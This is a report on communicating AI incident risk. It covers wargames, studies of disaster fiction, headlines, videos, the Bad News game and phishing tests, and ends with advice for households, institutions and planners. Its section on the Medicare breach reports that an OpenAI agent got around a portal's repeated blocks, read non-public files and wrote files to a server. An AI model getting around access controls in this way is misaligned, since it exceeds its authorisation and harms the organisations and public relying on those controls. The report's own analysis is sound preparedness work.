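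Players in Robot Insurgency advise the US president as members of a National Security Council committee. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. After the players discuss their response, the story moves forward a week. They learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

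The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible for the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They could hardly do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a prepared response plan and a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything.

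The conflict between these responses is a useful finding even without a control group, since any official can check the reasoning. The list of missing capabilities is weaker evidence about what a government should buy first, because it depends on the crisis RAND chose. In one of the four runs, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, who may not behave like the officials they played.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in this format, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. RAND has now run hundreds of these games, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but that total doesn't show what participants did afterwards.

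A government's involvement should make it easier to turn lessons into plans. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with participants from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary. A government would still have to adopt the recommendations.

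In Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing what the others will do. Across the 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, the facilitators noticed that teams often stole each other's AI secrets. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally, and teams usually cooperated only when a government forced them to.

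These patterns may reflect the facilitators' views as much as they reflect AI. Players can invent almost any move, and the facilitator decides whether it works. The three facilitators had also helped design the game, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games to support their memories. A facilitator who expects AI races to end badly could easily make them do so without meaning to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

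They describe in detail only the facilitators' changes of mind, such as greater concern that an AI race could lead to war, and left the evaluation of players to a later paper. Four of the games were for AI companies, where some players may have had the power to change real policies. Asking those players a year later what they had changed at work, and checking their answers against company documents, would test the game much better than asking whether they enjoyed it.

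## Tests of fiction, humour and games about AI risks

The players in Robot Insurgency and Intelligence Rising were mostly officials, analysts and AI specialists. Other people get their idea of an AI disaster from films, headlines and online videos. Studies of this material have usually measured what people believe about AI or which policies they support, both of which come well before action in the chain from reach to reduced harm. A few have tested a skill, such as spotting a false headline. Studies of phishing, in which fraudsters use emails to trick people into giving away passwords, record what people do.

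None of these studies tested whether a playful message gets more people to prepare for an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. For example, a family could prepare by agreeing a password in case a fraudster uses AI to copy a relative's voice. The evidence on stories, fear and games is therefore only indirect, and none of the studies tested a joke about AI.

### Menacing machines from films

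*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI, accompanied by randomly assigned pictures and text. Some saw film villains (Skynet and a robot from the Terminator films, and Ultron from the Marvel films). Others saw voice assistants, friendly household robots or no pictures. The text said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

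The pictures made no significant difference on their own. People who read only the warning supported AI slightly less than people who read only the promise (2.41 against 2.59, d = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from people who read neither message. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning. Pictures and text did interact significantly, so villains may strengthen a written warning. But this group had the lowest support of 16 combinations and only about 140 people, so chance has probably exaggerated the effect.

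The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found something similar in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they describe on Good Authority. Neither calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" nor asking about science-fiction films first, to bring them to mind, made people more opposed to the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially when the film questions came first, but they were a small part of the sample.

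These experiments show that a brief reminder of a film has little effect on most people. They can't measure the effect of watching such films for decades, and surveys of viewers don't settle that question either. In the preliminary findings of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots, whereas Carpenter and Young's heavy viewers were more wary of armed ones. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed an American panel for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* and found that science-fiction viewing was related to changes in support for AI only under some conditions. People who like robots presumably choose to watch films about them, so any of these associations could reflect viewers' existing tastes rather than an effect of the films.

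The effects may be weak partly because people can picture a disaster without expecting it. The young adults interviewed for *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) found dystopian futures vivid and easy to describe, often in terms borrowed from science fiction. Someone who can describe a robot uprising in detail may still think it very unlikely, and seeing more images of one won't change that.

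### Headlines about catastrophe

News reports seem to change beliefs more than film images do. Some critics worry that reports warning of human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

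The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support the critics. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they could expect three or four to look significant by luck. Once they corrected for that, this result fell just short of significance.

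The third experiment was larger and found a rise of 0.11 points instead. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so the headlines are unlikely to distract people much. People also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

Institutions could be distracted even if individuals aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can worry about several risks at once, but a ministry with one AI team has to choose what the team works on.

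Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. This was the outcome closest to action, but they report only the ratings in their article.

Longer articles can change views too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read several pages of excerpts from three articles warning about severe risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The study was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

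The result on society is very strong statistically, but the result on testing is doubtful. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the second set may have been worded in a way that led to gloomier answers. Another 718 people in the study answered the same questions after reading neutral articles. Comparing the two groups would have solved this problem, but Hou and colleagues looked only at how the 97 changed.

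*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a bigger change at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential disaster, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their views less. The audience was hardly typical, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and their median estimate was already 50% before the event. They also answered the second survey just after hearing the speaker, when some may have wanted to be agreeable.

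In Witte's model of fear and persuasion, these materials raise perceived threat but give the reader nothing to do about it. A household can store water against a power cut, but an article about human extinction suggests no comparable task, so readers may well try to control their fear rather than the danger. Campaigners have noticed that extinction messages don't get people to act for long. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from existing evidence and their own message test with 1,063 people that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and a message test can't show whether anyone would join a campaign.

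### Stories about one person's life

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a specific AI harm, such as facial recognition bias, a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Half the stories followed one victim, and the other half gave statistics about many victims.

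Concern rose after every story, and rose significantly more after those about one victim. The extra rise was small (a regression coefficient of 0.06), but it is more trustworthy than the general rise because Ward compared two kinds of story. Apparently no group read about something else, so some of the general rise could come from asking people about their concerns twice.

Stories can also help people think of more kinds of harm. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), a control group mostly named three kinds: worse health, loss of a service and loss of privacy. People who read stories named a wider range, and people who also discussed them named the widest, including political harms and violence. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more categories. The three groups scored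 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 possible kinds of harm.

The difference is large, although a group would also cover more categories simply by giving more answers. Covering more categories would help a hospital plan for an AI failure, because staff can't prepare for a harm nobody has thought of.

Two experiments with fiction made the participant the main character. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives and then writes the opening of a story in which something goes wrong for them. As they continue the story, the system suggests short phrases that they can accept or ignore. One experiment had 1,007 American participants and a story about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts in research funding. The other had 894 participants and a story about a cyberattack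 on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Some people read a ready-made story on a related subject. Others used the same system to write about something unrelated and rather playful, such as meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the advantage of the personal story in standard deviations, which can be read like d.

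| Outcome | Against a ready-made story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite attack: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both stories made the risk feel closer by about the same amount, but only the satellite story had much effect on policy support. Americans may already have firm views about public spending on science, but few have an opinion about satellite security. The science story had larger effects on people who knew little about the subject.

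The difference between the two columns shows how well the ready-made story worked. In the satellite experiment, it scored 0.52 higher than unrelated writing on closeness but only 0.13 higher on policy support, a difference that could be due to chance. A ready-made story can make a risk feel much closer while barely changing people's views on what to do about it.

The experiments can't show whether the personal details or the effort of writing made the difference, because people who read the ready-made story had neither. In the satellite experiment, the personal story had an advantage of 0.41 over the ready-made one in people's stated willingness to oppose funding cuts. Because this was only an intention, any effect on what they did would probably be smaller.

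The method would also suit an AI incident, though a cyberattack on satellites isn't one. For example, a person could write a story in which their mother gets a call from an AI copy of their voice. If the story ended with the two of them agreeing on a password, it would also give the writer a precaution to take.

### What a minute of video is worth

Online videos about AI risk have big audiences, but their makers face the same difficulty the CDC had with its zombie campaign. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to work out which channels give donors the best value. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched. They then weighted the total by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the rater agrees with that message, and divided the result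 by the cost, including unpaid time.

They estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. By comparison, they calculate that a dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement or on promoting an existing YouTube video buys about 8 minutes of viewing. A dollar would pay someone on the average global income to watch for 10 minutes.

Most of the channels' advantage over advertising may come from the weights given to their audiences. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost of Robert Miles's channel, one of the oldest on AI safety, at about $1 million and its viewing time at 31.6 million minutes. That is about 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, four times the figure for advertising. They then gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises his figure to about 380. It would be about 130 with the weight of 4 that they gave the audience of Rational Animations, a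 more expensive channel.

The data are uncertain too. Michael, one of the creators they rated, replied that they had greatly undercounted the viewing of his short videos and overstated his costs, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included weeks when Michael had worked unpaid. With that cost and Michael's viewing figures, the score would be roughly 120, which is far from both estimates. Two people who know the subject well can disagree about one channel's score by a factor of 20.

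Viewing time also doesn't measure what viewers remember, believe or do. The closest evidence of action is that three people told Abramovitch they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. A career change is a much bigger step than storing water, but these people might have found the field anyway, and nobody knows how many others entered it because of the videos.

The missing number, the share of viewers who do something useful that they wouldn't otherwise have done, matters more than any of the weights. Suppose a channel gets 30 minutes of viewing per dollar and each viewer watches for 10 minutes, so a dollar reaches three people. If one viewer in 1,000 acts, each action costs about $330. If one in 100,000 acts, each action costs about $33,000, even though the viewing figures are the same.

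Researchers can measure action by offering viewers something to do. According to its June 2026 registration, the trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* was designed to assign people at random to different videos and record whether they opted in to training in new job skills. Such training prepares people for losing a job to AI, not for an incident, but a video about voice fraud could similarly end with an offer to set up a family password.

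### Games that let players spread lies

Cambridge researchers and the Dutch media company DROG developed the game Bad News to teach players to resist manipulation. The game is based on inoculation theory. It exposes players to weak doses of manipulation to prepare them for stronger ones, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

The player plays a "fake news tycoon" who must gain followers while staying credible. *INDCOR White Paper 5* (2023) lists the six techniques players use: impersonating someone, stirring up emotion, discrediting critics, trolling, polarising people and inventing conspiracies. A player who has gained followers by posing as an official account should more easily notice when someone else does the same. The game has had more than a million players.

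In one experiment, nearly 200 people played either the misinformation game Bad News or Tetris. The Bad News players improved more at spotting manipulation and grew more confident in their judgements, according to the review *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026). But a player who rates false posts as less reliable may have learned to recognise them, or may just trust all posts less. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes this objection and recommends testing whether players can tell true posts from false ones.

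In an invented example, people believe 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones before playing. Their discrimination score, a standard measure of how well they tell the two apart, would be zero if they were guessing.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| After, if players are more discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
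| After, if players are only more suspicious | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |

Both games reduce belief in false headlines by the same amount, so a researcher who tested only false headlines would judge both successful, even though the second doesn't teach players to tell true headlines from false ones.

According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of the Tetris experiment included three true posts that the original researchers had shown to participants but left out of their report. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that the Bad News players became clearly more suspicious (d = 0.47), while their ability to tell true posts from false ones hardly changed (0.09). The Tetris players changed little on either measure (0.12 and 0.05).

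The reanalysis covered all available data on the game Bad News. In all but two cases, players became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. The experiment in *Mixed News* had much the same result. *Re-examining the bad news game* adds a test with Indian headlines, which also found no evidence that players got better at telling true from false.

More favourable evidence comes from more than 14,000 people who played online. They became better at telling misinformation from reliable content (d = 0.17), but suspicion also rose by 0.40 and there was no control group. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports the result a successful game should produce. Players rated false headlines as less accurate and true ones about the same, even though the false headlines didn't use the techniques from the game.

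However, this result depended on the order in which people saw two sets of headlines. Players improved significantly only when they saw set A before the game and set B after it. Their ratings of true headlines fell in that order and rose in the other, so the changes cancelled out in the average. The researchers acknowledge that the sets were probably unequal to begin with.

Overall, Bad News seems to make people more cautious and at best slightly more discerning, perhaps partly because players spend their time inventing falsehoods and get little practice at recognising something true. A game might do better if it mixed genuine and fake messages and told players immediately when they had wrongly rejected a genuine one. The problem may not affect every game. The *Landscape* review lists a South Korean trial of 210 people in their twenties that found better discernment but no increase in scepticism,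 the opposite of most Bad News studies.

Greater suspicion is sometimes useful. Someone who doubts a real call from their daughter and rings her back loses a minute, but someone who believes a fake one may lose their savings. For that kind of AI incident, a game that only makes people more suspicious could still be worth playing. But it would be dangerous if players then doubted a real evacuation order, so an emergency agency that uses such a game should test whether they still believe its warnings.

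A plain warning might give some of the same protection in seconds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Reading a general warning first helped people resist. The researchers also asked about people's general trust in AI, a sensible check on whether a warning has made them suspicious of everything. A developer who wants to show that an inoculation game is worth the time should compare it with both Tetris and a warning like this.

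### Phishing tests at work

Phishing is a good subject for measuring behaviour because an employer can send a harmless fake phishing email and record who clicks. Phishing also matters more now that criminals can use AI to write convincing messages in any language. Many companies use embedded training, in which an employee who falls for the fake email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake.

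Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months, and recorded clicks and dangerous actions such as entering a password. Employees who fell for an email were given embedded training, which resembles the immediate feedback in a good disaster game. The training did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and could even make them more susceptible.

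Some employees may have taken the training page as a sign that the company would catch their mistakes, and others may have closed it without reading. Whatever the reason, a good score on a quiz at the end of a game may not mean that players will spot fakes at work. The employees made their mistakes during ordinary work, while thinking about something else, whereas players in a game are already looking for fakes.

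More encouragingly, enough employees in the experiment reported suspicious emails, over a long period, for the company to detect new attacks quickly. One alert colleague can protect everyone else if reporting is easy and somebody acts on the report. An institution may therefore gain more from a good reporting button than from trying to ensure that no employee is ever fooled.

The same method could test playful advice about cloned voices. A bank could recruit customers who agree to receive test calls in the next six months, and randomly send them a funny video, a serious leaflet or nothing. Both messages would tell customers to agree a password with their family. Weeks later, a caller would ask for money using a copy of a relative's voice, with the relative's permission. The bank would record whether the customer asked for the password or rang back.

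With about 1,100 customers in each group, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who checked. It should also have some relatives make a genuine call and give the right password. If customers who had watched the video refused to believe those calls, the video would have made them more suspicious without making them better at recognising their own family.

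## Communicating AI incident risk to the public, institutions and emergency planners

People dealing with an AI incident may lack three advantages they have in a hurricane: forecasters can usually track the storm for days before it lands, nobody disputes what caused the damage, and the advice on water and torches barely changes from year to year. In an AI incident, people may notice only a dead phone line or a strange payment, and take weeks to find out whether a criminal, a foreign government, a software fault or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) is responsible. They may also get no warning. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

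Films have given people a vivid idea of an AI disaster, but few imagine an agent reading files on a government statistics website, which is much closer to what happened in Australia in 2026. The useful action also depends on what fails. Stored water helps after a storm or an earthquake, but not when a caller imitates a daughter's voice to ask for money. An agency therefore has to prepare people for a particular failure rather than for AI incidents in general, and tell them what to do whatever the cause.

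### The Medicare breach

At a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described how an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (*Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had set the agent to look into public spending on medicine. The website blocked it several times, but it found a way around the blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said he knew of no evidence that any individual had been affected.

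Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
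| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, which it found only by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Faster reporting can't shorten that part of the delay. OpenAI then took 29 days to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The last 14 days passed inside the Australian government.

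Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, then had to reassure the public. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him calling the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, not anyone's medical data. Most people needed to know that, but he also said the system had "not been in any way compromised". This was too strong, because Albanese had just told reporters that the agent had written files to the server and that investigators were still looking into it. Marles could have given the same reassurance about medical records, admitted that the investigation was unfinished and named a day for the next update.

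### A cryptography warning with a date

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US government's codebreaking agency), CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. Officials judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the risk was difficult to communicate because they would not describe it in detail or name the affected methods.

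Eight technology companies backed the government the same day. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they urged organisations to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography "as soon as possible", but gave no date. Post-quantum cryptography uses newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades.

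Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a second statement, with OpenAI alone. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards. They also promised to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to switch critical systems sooner.

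That date makes the warning more useful because it shows how urgently two companies that know the details are treating the problem. Customers can ask in July 2027 whether the companies kept their promise, and a hospital can ask its own suppliers the same question.

The companies kept their methods secret, which is reasonable while so many systems still use the old cryptography, but it means outsiders can't check for themselves how urgent the problem is. Soghoian suggested that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. That would help, because people could hear from someone who isn't selling a product or protecting secrets.

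The statement is weaker as advice to the public because the guidance it refers to gives householders nothing to do. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "everyone else" could respond by taking the steps the NSA had laid out. But according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, those steps are mainly for operators of classified and military networks and their contractors, and involve finding and removing certain encryption methods.

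### What households can do

The table matches each kind of event to a task. "Inferred" means the advice comes from other hazards, and "untested" means it rests on reasoning alone. None of the advice has been tested in a controlled trial that measured what people did about the AI threat.

| Event | Task beforehand | Action at the time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster copies a relative's voice and asks for money | Agree that everyone in the family will ring back | Hang up and ring the relative's usual number | Untested |
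| Phones, internet or card payments stop working | Write down important numbers and medicines, and keep some cash | Use the list and the cash | Inferred from storms and power cuts |
| False emergency information spreads | Save the official alerts page and find the local radio station | Check one of them before sharing the message | Untested |
| An AI agent or a criminal gets into an agency's records | None | Follow the agency's notice, even if the advice is to do nothing | Untested |
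| Researchers find a weakness in encryption | Turn on automatic updates | Nothing more | Inferred from ordinary software security |

A request for money triggers the call-back rule, however convincing the caller sounds, so nobody has to recognise a fake voice. Unlike the game Bad News, the rule shouldn't make people more suspicious in general, so a grandmother can chat to her grandson without wondering whether his voice is fake.

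A fraudster posing as a relative may claim to have a new phone, so families need to ring back on the number already in their address book. If nobody answers, the next step is to ring another relative rather than send the money. A family password also helps on the rare occasion when someone really has lost their phone, but people have to remember it and ask for it while frightened. Ringing back is easier, and it also works when the caller claims to be from the bank.

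A campaign about outages can leave out AI, because a paper list of phone numbers is just as useful when a storm brings down the network as when an AI agent does. Not everyone can spare cash to set aside, so an agency should put the free list first and suggest cash only to people who can.

Advice about false information could backfire if people stop to check a real evacuation order. An agency could tell people that if a message says to move away from a fire or flood and the route looks safe, they should go and check the message on the way, because an unnecessary trip does little harm. If a message asks for money, passwords or personal details, they should do nothing until they have checked it.

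Households can do almost nothing about some AI risks. They can't stop someone stealing a model from a developer, replace the encryption in their bank's computers or supervise an agent in a laboratory. A campaign about these risks would frighten or amuse people without giving them a way to reduce the danger. Governments should still publish the facts, since voters may want to change the law, but they shouldn't present them as household preparedness advice.

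A specific notice telling people they don't need to act can be far more helpful than a general instruction to stay alert. Services Australia's *How you can protect your personal information after a data breach* tells people whose concession card has been exposed that they don't need a new one and can keep using it. It also explains how to ask for extra security checks if they're worried about their customer number.

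### What institutions can do

More than 100 companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. Some of the companies sell AI and security services, so they stand to gain from the alarm, but sensible preparations are worth making even if the companies are wrong about the timing.

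An institution first needs a way to work without its AI systems. For example, if a medical practice uses AI to sort appointment requests, its receptionists need a paper form and a rule for spotting urgent cases when the system stops. The practice can test whether they could cope by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet afternoon. This advice is inferred from ordinary computer failures.

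The system could also keep running but make mistakes, such as marking chest pain as routine. Nobody would switch to the paper forms, because the system would seem to be working. A doctor could check a random sample of requests every day. If the system misjudges 5% of requests, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. This suggestion is an inference from quality control in factories, and it works only if the doctor judges each request before seeing the system's answer.

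The Medicare breach shows why institutions need a named contact for urgent warnings. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox only once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI should have telephoned someone, and the agency should have sent messages from that inbox straight to the people on duty. A shared directory of contacts at AI developers and public agencies would make both easier. No one has tested such a directory, but it would cost very little.

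The content of the first message also matters. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", a phrase that suits a routine tip from a researcher. It would have been better to open by saying that an OpenAI agent had entered the agency's server without permission on 18 June (US time). The company could then have listed what it knew and didn't know, what the agency should check that day, and when it would write again. It could have sent that message in August and the full account later. This format is untested for AI incidents.

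The developer and the agency also need to agree who will tell the public. Information Age reports that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An early announcement might have been better for the public than another week of silence, but two contradictory accounts would have been worse. A developer and an agency can settle in advance who speaks first and how long either may wait for the other.

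Rehearsal would expose many of these faults. In a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, intelligence agencies told leaders that "it is not enough to have controls" and that they must be confident the controls will work in a real incident. An agency could ask a developer to send a practice warning in the middle of a weeknight, then record how long it takes to reach someone who can shut down the affected system. We infer the value of such exercises from other emergencies, such as the Manchester bombing, where staff had found and fixed faults through earlier exercises.

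Giving staff an easy way to report suspicious emails, as in the phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, is the only recommendation to institutions that counts as tested. A manager can also list the systems that use encryption and ask each supplier when it will switch to a new method. This is untested as a way to speed up the change, but the manager will at least learn which suppliers have no plan.

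### What emergency planners can use

Emergency planners mostly don't need a separate plan for AI. All-hazards planning prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power, whatever the cause. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to keep emergency plans. The advice to start from these plans is inferred from other hazards, and the additions in the table are untested.

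| Consequence | Existing plan | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power, phones or payments fail | Utility failure and business continuity plans | Assume that neighbouring regions have the same failure and can't lend staff |
| Someone gets into computer systems | Cyber incident plan | A contact at each major AI developer, which may have the only full record of what its agent did |
| False warnings spread | Public warning plan | A second channel where people can check a message, in case someone copies an official's voice |
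| Many people are hurt | Mass-casualty plan | Nothing specific to the cause |

Planners should also check whether their own response depends on the systems that might fail. A control room that uses AI to transcribe emergency calls could lose that tool in the same incident that increases the number of calls.

Several laws require developers to report incidents to a public authority, but these reports may not reach local planners. The table lists the main terms of California's SB 53 (2025) and the EU AI Act (2024).

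| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with very large amounts of computing | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
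| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | Generally 15 days, 10 after a death, and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |

Planners should confirm the current dates with these authorities, because lawmakers can amend either law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

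A breach like Australia's might not trigger either law. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent getting round another organisation's website and reading aggregated statistics probably fits none of these. The EU's definition of a serious incident centres on harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so it probably wouldn't cover the breach either. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter about cyberattacks and asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

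Deadlines like these would have helped in the Australian case. If OpenAI had recorded the breach on 12 August and had to report it within 15 days, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a five-day deadline, it would have heard by 17 August, though the breach would still have been almost two months old.

Australia hasn't yet created such a duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation from the government's review that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, so it has agreed only to consider such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

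California's SB 53 suits planners best because it sends incident reports to an emergency agency. But it doesn't require the agency to alert counties, and the yearly summary the agency must publish from 2027 will be anonymised. In the EU, the reports go to regulators who supervise products and AI models, not to the people who run shelters and sirens. Planners could ask whoever receives the reports to immediately forward the location, the service affected, the action needed and the time of the next update. This suggestion is untested, and planners would still need to watch for failures locally.

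### When a joke about AI is reasonable

An agency can reasonably joke about an AI risk before an event to get people's attention, if the joke comes with one easy task. This is inferred from other hazards. Voice-clone fraud is the best candidate, because the task, calling the person back on their usual number, is free and takes a minute. In a short film, a woman might get a call in her grandfather's cloned voice, begging for bail money. She rings his usual number and finds him at home, struggling to open a jar of pickles. The joke shows viewers what to do without making fun of a victim.

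Film robots would be a worse choice. They draw attention to something a household can't do anything about, and they could trivialise AI fraud if people conclude that it is science fiction too.

Fraud also happens all year, so on any day some of the people who see the film will have just lost money. A bank should avoid showing it to customers who have recently reported a fraud, and any agency should be able to withdraw it within an hour if a large attack begins. The joke should be about the fraudster or ordinary family life, never about a victim who paid.

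Institutions can reasonably use a playful scenario to practise a procedure, as long as the plan and the people are real. Staff posters about the button for reporting suspicious emails could also be funny, though this is untested. Notices between organisations about a real incident should be plain, because a tired person on a night shift has to understand them at once.

Planners can use the same freedom in exercises, but live warnings should never contain jokes. A funny warning seems cruel and is harder to tell from a hoax, which matters more when anyone can produce a convincing fake. If every real warning uses the same plain format, people are more likely to notice a fake that doesn't.

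An AI developer shouldn't joke about its own failure, even when nobody is hurt. In the German experiment, people trusted a city government slightly less when it joked. A developer would probably lose more trust, because people may think it is treating harm from a product it profits from as a joke. This comparison is an inference, since nobody has tested a developer's jokes.

OpenAI chose the right tone after the Medicare breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises and admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. But it also calls the breach part of "an emerging global challenge", which makes its responsibility sound smaller. A plain apology also couldn't undo the delay, which Albanese had criticised along with the use of a public inbox.

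### A pilot on voice-clone fraud

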